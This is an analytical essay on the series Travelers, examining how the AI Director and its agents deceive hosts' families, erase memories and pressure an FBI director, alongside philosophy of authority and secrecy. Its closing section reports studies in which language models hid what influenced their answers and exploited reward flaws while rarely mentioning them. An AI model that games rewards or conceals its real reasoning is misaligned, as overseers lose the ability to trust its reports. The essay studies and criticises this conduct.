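Protocol 5 keeps a host's family from learning that the host has died, so they cannot grieve. In "Room 101", travelers take over a mother, father and son moments before a car crash. The transfer into the daughter, Charlotte, fails, and she survives as herself. MacLaren sends her to her grandparents until the three travelers have finished their mission. Later somebody, probably the Faction, overwrites Charlotte as well, and the new traveler kills the family.

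Some households do better with the traveler than with the person who was replaced. The new Jeff brings Carly breakfast, whereas the old one had beaten her and, in the original history, killed her host. David falls in love with the Marcy who replaced his client. But he and Kat are both wrong about who the travelers are when their relationships with them begin.

For Kat, this includes sex. She agrees to sleep with her husband, not knowing that he is dead and that another man, MacLaren, is in his body. Protocol 5 gives MacLaren a reason never to tell her. Metawitches says that he "essentially raped" her. MacLaren comes to love Kat, but she still doesn't have the information she would need to choose him.

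By the third season, people who suspect the truth are meeting in a church hall. In "Naomi", a woman tells this support group that her husband became a completely different person and kept saying she was the crazy one. Metawitches suggests that travelers must learn to do this to manage families. One woman's account is weak evidence of a policy, though MacLaren treats Kat in much the same way. The group isn't a safe place to talk either, because Traveler 5416 attends in Jeff's body after Jeff's colleague invites him to join. He rinses his mouth with liquor first so that he smells like Jeff.

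### What the memory drug erased

Kat learns the truth once, in the episode "001", when Traveler 001 kidnaps the people closest to the team and shows them the confessions. By the end of the episode, she and David have understood their situation and begun to act on it. Kat tells MacLaren that her husband is dead and slaps him, and David doesn't want Marcy to touch him.

The travelers then erase what these people have learned with a memory inhibitor, a drug that suppresses the last 24 hours of memory. In "Ilsa", flashbacks show David and Kat fighting as travelers inject them by force. MacLaren justifies the erasure by citing Protocol 5, which he calls "the mission". Carly, who never wants to see Jeff again, is furious that MacLaren has discovered the importance of the mission only now, after he and Marcy risked everything for Kat and David.

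According to Metawitches, the captivity lasted 31 hours, so the drug can't erase all memory of it. The travelers explain the remaining hours with a story about a delusional serial killer whom MacLaren was about to catch. Travelers in the FBI then question the victims. David invents most of the explanation himself, and the agent questioning him agrees with it.

Philip's friend Ray, a lawyer with a gambling problem, gets a different story. Philip tells him they won enough on bets to pay off Ray's loan shark, then drank until Ray passed out. Ray hugs Philip and says he loves him, although shortly before he had felt used and told Philip they weren't friends. The drug has made him forget that grievance, and the false story of a win rewards his gambling addiction.

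Jeff's heavy drinking makes him resistant to the drug, and his memories start to return. Metawitches argues that Kat and David also keep a physical memory of fighting off an assault. David, afraid of another attack, buys a gun and begins cleaning it while it is still loaded. Marcy listens in on him through his phone, then agrees to teach him to defend himself, but she can't tell him that she was one of the people he had wanted to get away from.

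Kat is right to fear MacLaren. She had already lost a day of memory after the plane crash in "Bishop", and in "Ilsa" she imagines accusing him of drugging her both times. In her daydream he sighs, says he will have to start over and comes at her with a syringe. In "Naomi" she tells her therapist that she doesn't feel safe with MacLaren and can't explain why. MacLaren laughs at the idea, then storms out of the session when his team needs him.

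That evening MacLaren shows Kat a video that Philip has made from recordings of her voice. In it, she seems to ask the FBI for an experimental drug to take away her fear. Metawitches and MetaFilter both describe the scene. The team is using the video to fake the consent it had needed before the first injection. MacLaren tells Kat that the Bureau filmed her to prove she had consented, and she believes him and is relieved.

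The relief lasts two episodes. At the end of "Trevor", as Doux Reviews recounts, Kat takes him to the place where she and her husband met seventeen years earlier, and he doesn't know why they are there. No drug or edited video can help him pass this test, and in "David" she throws him out.

The Director doesn't need to order each lie, because its rules require travelers to keep their hosts' lives going and their own origin secret. The drug lets them do both after somebody has found out. The secrecy protects the programme and may protect the families from its enemies. But David and Kat were in danger because they lived with travelers, and the drug took away their chance to leave.

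### The FBI director's bargain

In "Ilsa", the FBI is 23 minutes away from a worldwide assault on the travelers when Yates asks FBI director Stevenson to call it off. He changes his mind only when she repeats a message that the Director delivered through her dying mother. The message says that the bargain Stevenson made one autumn morning was "not with his God, but with me."

Stevenson explains afterwards that he was in a hospital room that morning with his daughter, Claire, who had a rare cancer and very little time left. She suddenly spoke a message, which Metawitches quotes as "I will save her life. But there will come a day of reckoning." MetaFilter gives almost the same words. Claire began to improve the next morning. Stevenson thought God had answered him and never told anyone. Since learning about the travelers' technology, he has lain awake thinking about it.

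Stevenson has his daughter because of the Director's help, which makes its request hard to refuse. The secrecy gives the Director two further advantages. Stevenson thought he was dealing with God, so he couldn't ask who wanted the favour or what it would be. He also told nobody, which lets the Director prove its identity years later by mentioning the conversation.

"Bargain" is a generous word for this, because in both accounts the voice at the bedside tells Stevenson what it will do and what will follow, without asking him to agree. He may have been praying and offering anything in return, but he would have been making that promise to someone else.

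The Director doesn't threaten to make Claire ill again. It doesn't need to, because her father has seen it cure her overnight and can imagine it undoing the cure. It has also told Yates that the FBI must cancel the assault or face "an unstoppable series of civilization ending events". This could be an honest forecast of what will happen without the travelers, but it is hard to distinguish from a threat because the Director can change history.

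Yates knows even less than Stevenson about what she is supporting. In the war room, his deputy, Oslin, tells her how travelers arrive, a process the FBI regards as murder. Yates is appalled. The Director had asked her to plead for its agents without telling her this. Oslin's main example is a task force of FBI agents whom travelers overwrote together. Metawitches points out that the Faction did that, not the Director. The charge of murder still applies to the Director's own programme, which began its work inside the FBI by replacing MacLaren.

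The best case for the Director is that calling off the assault saved many lives. The FBI's operation had already killed a team in Serbia, and MacLaren's team was badly outnumbered. The Director had tried persuasion first, through Ilsa. But when that failed, it used Stevenson's private debt for Claire to settle a public decision. He cancelled the operation, and the discussion moved on from the hosts, whose deaths he had called murder a few minutes earlier.

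The Director also hastens the death of Yates's mother without consulting either woman. Doctors had told Yates that her mother was essentially brain-dead but would take some time to die, and Yates wanted to be with her. Metawitches thinks that sparing her mother a long death was also a kindness, but calls this a matter of opinion.

### Exposure and the arrangement with the FBI

The Director tells Yates that discovery was inevitable at this stage of the Grand Plan and that cooperation with the authorities is "now the optimal path". By then, the Director had little secrecy left to protect. In the episode "001", Wakefield, a traveler inside the FBI, warns MacLaren that agencies around the world already know about the travelers and think they are terrorists. Traveler 001 then releases the confessions, and an article calls MacLaren a time-traveling terrorist.

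Most of the public doesn't believe the truth about travelers. The traveler who now occupies 001's former body says he had stopped taking his medication, and Traveler 5069 writes code to remove the videos from the record. SciFi TV Rewatch's *Episode 281 Travelers S03E02 Yates* (2018) says people come to see travelers much as they see aliens. The way the truth came out makes anyone who repeats it look foolish, including the people in the church hall.

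The television host in "Yates" spreads inflammatory rumours about travelers, and some of his fans attack a candidate for Congress and kill the candidate's wife. A traveler then overwrites the host and, posing as him, apologises on screen for cynically manipulating his followers. The apology may prevent more violence, but the host had said that travelers were a danger, and one of them killed him and used his body to retract the claim.

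Under the new arrangement, Yates becomes MacLaren's partner and the FBI's liaison with his team. This gives the government its first regular view of what the travelers are doing, but little control over them. The television host and Jeff are both overwritten after Stevenson's decision, so the arrangement evidently doesn't protect hosts. MacLaren's team keeps things from Yates. In "Naomi" it brings the runaway program to Teslia's laboratory without telling Yates, and MacLaren thanks Teslia for keeping quiet. In "Archive" MacLaren asks Yates to help a traveler whom the police have arrested for murders his host committed, and the team breaks the man out of custody.

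By the finale, Yates has pulled a gun on MacLaren, as Metawitches notes, and accused the travelers of speeding up the collapse and doing more harm than good. The travelers did save thousands of people near the power station, and 11,000 whom an antimatter explosion would have killed early in the first season. But nuclear missiles are on the way and may kill many of them after all, so Yates is probably right about her own timeline. Kat's complaint would hold even if the plan had worked.

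### How critics judge the Director

Adam Nieri, who wrote the Mind Matters review, takes Claire's recovery to mean that the gods people have believed in don't exist, but that the Director is a real and benevolent one. The message to Stevenson partly supports this reading, because the Director claims credit for what looked like God's work. But Nieri pays little attention to what the Director wants in return, and none to Yates's mother, who dies delivering the demand. He also objects at length that an unborn child gets no choice about an abortion the characters discuss, yet he describes the use of hosts without asking whether they had a choice.

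Traveler 001 criticizes worship of the Director within the series. In the episode "001", while Simon works on the machine, 001 complains that "mankind created the power to build God" and then blindly obeyed it. He is a murderer defending himself, so his speech doesn't settle the question. Still, a series that was wholly uncritical of the Director would be unlikely to include such a clear argument from its enemy.

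Gizmodo's *Travelers Reminds Us to Never Trust Anybody Who Shows Up from the Future*, written for io9 after the first season, reads the show as a warning about good intentions. It compares the Director to electricity, atomic bombs and smartphones, which were supposed to improve life until human nature turned them into "tools of threat and oppression." The Faction's later use of mind transfer fits this comparison well. But the Director, unlike those inventions, chooses whom to kill, and it selected the hosts itself before any rebel had touched the technology. The review's examples of what body-snatching does to individual lives are the travelers' troubles with addiction, other people's children and other people's parents.

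Metawitches gave the harshest verdict after the same season, calling the Director an unfeeling machine whose amorality "is its own form of evil." It argued that the Director treats people as disposable and usually kills those who get in its way. Later episodes make "unfeeling" less certain. The Director apologises to Trevor for his illness, and in "Naomi" it leaves a message in his mind for Grace that turns out to be a hug, so it at least understands what she would like. But Trevor and Grace are its own agent and a program it made, and nobody reports an apology to Naomi, Kat or Yates.

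In its recap of "Ilsa", Metawitches also defends the Director by comparing the Grand Plan to a recipe, which nobody should judge by how it tastes halfway through. This would be a fair reply to travelers who complain that the future hasn't improved yet, but it doesn't help the hosts, who won't be there to see the result. The Director also abandons the plan before finishing it.

In *Ask The Experts*, a Matters Journal feature by Szumer and Laird, the software developer and poet Benjamin Laird is more interested in the people who trust the Director. He notes that we already hand over much of our lives to software that no single person fully understands, and asks when we will start handing over entire decisions. He also uses the false records about Marcy and Philip to argue that the Director can work only from what appears to be true. Both points apply well to the travelers, who grew up under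 the Director's rule and rely on its knowledge. But Kat never delegated anything to the Director, and its decisions reach her through people who did.

Alexis Gunderson, in Paste's *TV Rewind*, reads the series as radical climate politics. She cites the travelers' vow to repair the Earth even if it means they will never be born, and their astonishment at fresh air, apples and birds. She argues that a threat to everyone's existence calls for radical solutions. She is right about how much the travelers will give up, but she treats the hosts mainly as a hazard for the travelers, because the hosts' bodies are often in worse condition than the record implies. Jennifer Bisset's 2023 CNET review, quoted by Rotten Tomatoes, concludes that what people do now will shape the years to come, and that they can't expect anyone from the future to save them.

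## When is it reasonable to obey a planner whose reasons cannot be checked?

Critics disagree about whether the Director is good, but a traveler who receives an order has to act before anyone can settle that. Philosophers have asked when a person should follow orders without judging each one on its merits. Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, answered that nobody should, because everyone has a duty to act on their own view of right and wrong. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz replied in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people sometimes act worse by insisting on judging for themselves.

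### Raz's test of authority

On Raz's account, an order binds people if they would act better on their own reasons by following it than by trying to work out what those reasons require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains three related claims. Orders should rest on reasons people already have. An order then replaces those reasons in a person's thinking, although people may still refuse in clear cases. And for some choices, it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Government psychologists might pick better friends for a man than he would, but he should still pick them himself.

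In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Adriana Placani (2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member may not care about the toys but still want the club to run well. The board knows more about running a marina, so she does better to follow its rule than to think the matter through herself.

The Director passes part of this test easily. The travelers vowed to undo their ancestors' errors, so its orders serve an aim they already have. It can also read centuries of records that they can't. Raz thought the ability to coordinate people was another major source of a government's legitimacy, perhaps the main one, and the Director coordinates thousands of agents. But Protocol 6 forbids teams from contacting each other, so the Director has created some of the need for a coordinator.

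Someone can pass Raz's test on one matter and fail it on another. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, while a valid order gives its recipient a reason to act. The Director is an excellent authority on when a plane will crash, but that alone doesn't show that MacLaren should let its passengers die.

Raz's exception for clear cases gives travelers little help. Most people would think an order to shoot a boy while he prays is a clear case for refusing. But MacLaren believes the Director sometimes has to order terrible things, so even this order doesn't seem clearly wrong to him.

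Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, raised a different problem by adapting a story by Bernard Williams. George hates the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would do the job worse than anyone else and so slow production. George acts better on his own reasons by taking Nazi orders, which seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Nathan Adams responds by requiring that an authority also be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power over other people's duties. The Director accepts some responsibility when it apologises to Trevor for his illness, but it also stages trials as traps, which makes it hard to trust.

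### The history nobody sees

Raz revised the account in a later article, *The Problem of Authority*. Placani quotes its condition that people must be able to know that an authority passes the test. Otherwise, Raz says, their belief in it is "haphazard".

To know whether obeying the Director works out better than using their own judgment, travelers would have to compare a history in which the team obeys with one in which it doesn't, but the team lives through only one of them. In "11:27", for example, nobody finds out whether Philip's alternatives would have worked, because of the second bomb. Travelers who arrive later can report that the future is still terrible, but they come from the history in which the team obeyed, so they don't know what disobedience would have led to.

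"17 Minutes" shows what better evidence would look like, since the Director attempts the same rescue repeatedly and can compare the results. But only the Director has records of these attempts. In the version where the rescue works, the gunmen never kill MacLaren's team, so its members don't remember dying in the earlier ones.

A traveler can best judge the Director by checking its forecasts. The travelers had a forecast for Helios, and when it proved wrong, they should have become less confident in the Director's long-range predictions, even though its short-range ones kept coming true. Most missions come with no stated purpose, so the team has no forecast to check.

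Placani raises three problems with meeting Raz's condition, and the travelers run into all of them. A person can have good reason to act as if an authority is legitimate without having good reason to believe that it is. Many travelers are in this position once they know that the Faction can send orders too. People may also have no way to weigh a better result against the value of deciding for themselves. When Marcy and Grace argue over the reload, Marcy defends her right to choose and Grace defends the value of life, but neither has a way to compare the two.

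Finally, it can be unclear what counts as a better result. Saving Shelter 41, for example, also divided the survivors. A traveler who wanted to know whether obedience had improved the future would first have to decide how much unity matters.

Placani also draws on the philosopher Ulrike Heuer's point that a false belief can explain why someone acted, and may excuse them, but can't justify what they did. This applies to the teams that spread the Faction's plague. They should be excused because they had some reason to think they were saving lives, but they were still wrong to follow the orders.

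### How far should harmful orders lower trust?

A traveler who can't compare histories can still ask which kind of planner is more likely to give a particular order. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the series.

Suppose a traveler is 90% sure that the planner is good, which means odds of 9 to 1. The traveler also thinks that a bad planner would give harmful-looking orders, such as an order to let a child die, twice as often as a good one, which needs them only occasionally. Each such order then halves the odds that the planner is good. After one order the odds are 9 to 2, or about 82%, and after five they are 9 to 32, or about 22%.

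| Harmful-looking orders so far | Trust if a bad planner gives them twice as often | Trust if both planners give them equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 90% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 53% | 90% |
| 4 | 36% | 90% |
| 5 | 22% | 90% |

The result depends almost entirely on how often the traveler thinks a good planner would give such orders. Trevor defends the order to kill Aleksander by saying that nobody can understand the steps the Director has to take. He comes close to claiming that a good planner would give such orders as often as a bad one. If so, the traveler's trust in the Director stays at 90% no matter how many children it orders the team to kill.

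This defence has a consequence that Trevor doesn't mention. If good and bad planners give harmful-looking orders equally often, they must also give harmless-looking orders equally often. A traveler who excuses the order to kill Aleksander on these grounds therefore can't treat the order to spare him as evidence that the Director is kind.

A traveler who does count harmful orders against the planner can also regain trust. Suppose a good planner's orders look harmful 20% of the time and a bad planner's 40% of the time. Each harmless-looking order then multiplies the odds that the planner is good by 4/3. If one harmful-looking order has lowered trust to 82%, two harmless-looking ones raise it to 89%, and one more raises it to 91%. But a bad planner that knows this could send a few harmless-looking orders before asking for something terrible.

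The calculation also assumes that each order is separate evidence. A traveler learns less from five orders that all serve one desperate mission than from five that serve unrelated missions.

Obeying can be reasonable even when a traveler's trust is low. At 22% trust, obeying does more good than harm on average if a good planner's order would do at least 3.6 times as much good as a bad planner's would do harm. The Director says it is saving humanity, which makes almost any order seem worth the risk. But a bad planner could say the same, so a large promised benefit isn't reason enough to obey without some evidence that the order will produce it.

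### The case against secret rule

Secrecy makes all these judgments harder, but Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, defended it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Sidgwick argued that an act can be right when done in secret even if it would be wrong in public, though he admitted that this was paradoxical.

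Sidgwick's reasoning is clearest in the case of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses. A lie may sometimes do more good than harm, but if everyone knew that lying was sometimes right, people would lose their dislike of it and lie far too often. Sidgwick concluded that the few people who can judge the exceptions well should keep them secret, along with the idea that secrecy can make an act right.

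The legal philosopher David Luban calls Sidgwick's idea that secrecy should itself be kept secret "conspiratorial utilitarianism". Protocol 2H works in much the same way, since historians must hide that they receive updates as well as what they learn from them.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He objected that an elite would govern people by principles it kept from them. Williams (2009) also argued in *The point of view of the universe* that the theory separates the justification of an act from the dispositions that make someone the person they are. MacLaren's marriage shows the effect of that separation. He loves Kat, but he has her drugged because the mission requires it.

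John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a conception of justice should work when people know it and know that others know it. Eggleston's *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013) distinguishes this from two weaker demands, that a moral theory should never tell everyone to reject it and that it should never tell even some people to reject it. Rawls later added that people must be able to tell what the rules require and whether others are following them. Travelers know the six ordinary protocols and can often see when a teammate breaks one. But no protocol binds the Director, so they have no rule to check it against.

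Philosophers still disagree about Sidgwick. Eggleston argues that even the most plausible version of the publicity condition is too strict a requirement for a moral theory, since people might be better off not believing the truth about morality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick and say that we can accept secret exceptions while still feeling disapproval of them. Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality*, replies that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance.

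The case against the Director's secrecy holds whichever side of this argument is right. Even if a moral theory might be true when nobody should know it, a ruler that makes mistakes needs people who can point them out. David, for example, could have corrected Marcy's invented profile in one sentence if anyone had asked him.

### Would disclosure defeat the plan?

The best defense of the Director is that it couldn't carry out the plan in public. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) quotes the political theorist Dennis Thompson making this point about democracies, where some policies would work badly or not at all if governments revealed them. For example, police can't infiltrate a gang if they announce where they will place their agents.

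This reply seems to fail a test Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795, which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle couldn't survive being made public. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a surprise raid on the mafia isn't unjust merely because announcing the date would ruin it. Citizens can know and debate the rule that allows surprise raids while the police keep each date secret. *People's right to know and state secrecy* quotes Thompson's phrase for this arrangement, "second order publicity about first order secrecy".

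Luban suggests telling innocent secrets from guilty ones by asking why publicity would ruin the plan. If people would ruin it for morally good reasons, that is a sign the plan is unjust. The police may keep the date of a mafia raid secret because the mafia has no good reason to escape it.

#### Secrecy towards the travelers

The travelers come close to Thompson's arrangement. They know before they leave that the Director will hide the purpose of most missions, and most of them volunteer anyway. Their consent isn't entirely free, because they grew up in shelters that the Director ran. David Hume compared people in this position to a man carried onto a ship, who stays aboard only because he would otherwise have to jump into the sea. His staying doesn't prove that he accepts the captain's authority. A common answer is that people often make binding commitments to avoid something terrible, as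 when they buy health insurance. That seems right for the volunteers, who could have stayed in the shelters, but it doesn't work for historians, whom the Director chose as infants.

The volunteers' consent also doesn't cover everything the Director hides. They agreed to missions with secret purposes, but not necessarily to teammates who must lie about secret updates or to hearings held only to trap someone. The Director could tell recruits that such things happen, without saying when.

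Grace's argument for Protocol 2, that fear would paralyse informed travelers, is harder to answer. By Luban's standard, the argument should trouble Grace, since fear for one's family is a good reason to hesitate. But the travelers could agree in advance not to learn their families' fates, much as a surgeon might agree not to operate on relatives.

#### Secrecy towards people of the present

The practical case for secrecy is stronger in the present. A host who knew when death was coming would try to avoid it, which would change the historical record. Soldiers such as Major Gleason would seize the technology. The FBI's planned assault shows that the Director had reason to avoid exposure.

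Luban's standard distinguishes these cases. Gleason wants antimatter for weapons, so the Director has a good reason to keep it from him. A host would spoil the plan just by staying alive, and Kat would spoil it by leaving a man who isn't her husband. Because both would have excellent reasons for acting this way, the need to deceive them counts against the plan.

Nobody in the present has agreed to a general rule that allows this secrecy, either. Raz's test can't establish the missing authority, because it concerns people who do better by following the orders they receive, and most hosts receive none. The Director still has power over them, so its defenders have to show that it may use that power without the hosts' agreement.

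Some philosophers think that a government may use force without consent when it is needed for something as urgent as rescuing people from violent disorder. Preventing the collapse of civilisation is at least as urgent. A. John Simmons objects that a state which annexes its neighbour's territory doesn't gain the right to rule there just by ruling well, and the Director has in effect annexed an earlier century. The Director's defenders must also show that secret rule was necessary, and MacLaren's letter to Samantha Burns suggests that a warning to the right scientist might have dealt with Helios.

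In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska doubts that necessity can ever give a ruler authority, because a government that may break a rule in an emergency can stretch the exception to meet each new threat, and soon the exception has no limit. Protocol Alpha is an exception of this unlimited kind, since it suspends every other protocol whenever the Director decides that a mission is critical.

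Mokrosinska leaves rulers one defence, based on a distinction by the philosopher David Owen. A ruler justifies an act by giving reasons for it in advance. If the ruler can't do so, the act remains wrong, but later events may vindicate it if the community has no reason, all things considered, to regret it. People near the Seaton power station might say this about the messenger that saved them. This defence doesn't cover the programme as a whole, because the Director marked the programme as a failure.

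### Rule by opaque algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which computer algorithms shape how people take part in public decisions. Tax authorities, for example, might use an algorithm to choose whom to audit. He isn't describing an AI that seizes power for its own ends.

Danaher distinguishes two worries about such systems: hiddenness, where a system collects or uses people's data without their knowledge, and opacity, where people can't understand the grounds for its decisions. Kat suffers mainly from hiddenness, and telling her the truth would remove it. Trevor worries about opacity. He knows the Director exists and can even talk to it, but he thinks no human could follow its reasoning.

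Opacity matters to Danaher because he thinks the people affected by a decision should be able to understand it and take part in making it. He thinks a decision's legitimacy also depends on both its results and the fairness of the procedure, since torturing witnesses might produce accurate verdicts and a fair procedure might lead to terrible results.

The danger comes from an argument that the philosopher David Estlund described. If some people are better at finding the right answers, and right answers make decisions legitimate, it seems those people should rule. Danaher applies this argument to algorithms instead of people. The travelers accept the same argument when they conclude that the Director has a right to command them because it knows more than they do. Danaher considers resisting such systems or helping people keep up with them, but doubts that either will work without giving up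 other things people value.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opaque rule is illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, but that opacity isn't wrong in itself. It adds that algorithms may be unable to have such duties. That may be true of a program that selects tax returns, but the Director apologises and makes amends for its errors, so it behaves like something that can owe people an explanation.

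*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether whoever governs them does so legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution. Those who govern owe an explanation to the whole community, so a private explanation to one affected person isn't enough. The Director's private thanks to Grace after her trial fall well short of this standard.

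Lazar's argument also weakens Trevor's excuse that the Director's plans are too complicated to explain. Whether an explanation is good depends on what its audience needs to know and can understand. Someone building a model castle needs instructions, while someone judging a ruler needs evidence that it rules properly. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar wants governing systems to show that their data are suitable evidence, that their decision-making is robust and that they make the right decisions for the right reasons.

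The Director could do much of this without describing billions of possible futures. It could tell travelers how often a host's record had turned out to be false, or what share of missions had the effect it predicted. These figures wouldn't identify any host or reveal what had happened to anyone's family. Travelers could use them instead of guesses when deciding how much to trust the Director.

### Do real AI models give their real reasons?

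MacLaren usually gets no reasons at all. Users of present-day AI have a different problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. It learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings it mentioned the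 flaw less than 2% of the time.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a milder problem without planting any hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. Some models contradicted themselves by answering yes to both questions or no to both, and argued plausibly each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. This method catches only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so it would miss many of the omissions that Chen's team found. Newer models have replaced all of these models, so the exact rates are out of date.

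Real systems also lack three features that make the Director worth obeying when it is right. The Director is one planner, while rival companies build many models that don't share a plan. Lazar warns that software can still concentrate power. Courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending and whose workings are secret, so one company's choices can affect defendants across the country. The Director also has a fixed goal, while a present-day model works on whatever task its user sets, within limits its developer has tried to train into it. Finally, the Director can read what happened centuries after an order. A present-day model may receive test results for its code, but it has no record of the distant future.

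People can test a model in a way the travelers can't test the Director. Chen's team could ask a model the same question with and without the hint and see what difference the hint made, but MacLaren can't live through a mission twice to find out what would have happened if he had refused.
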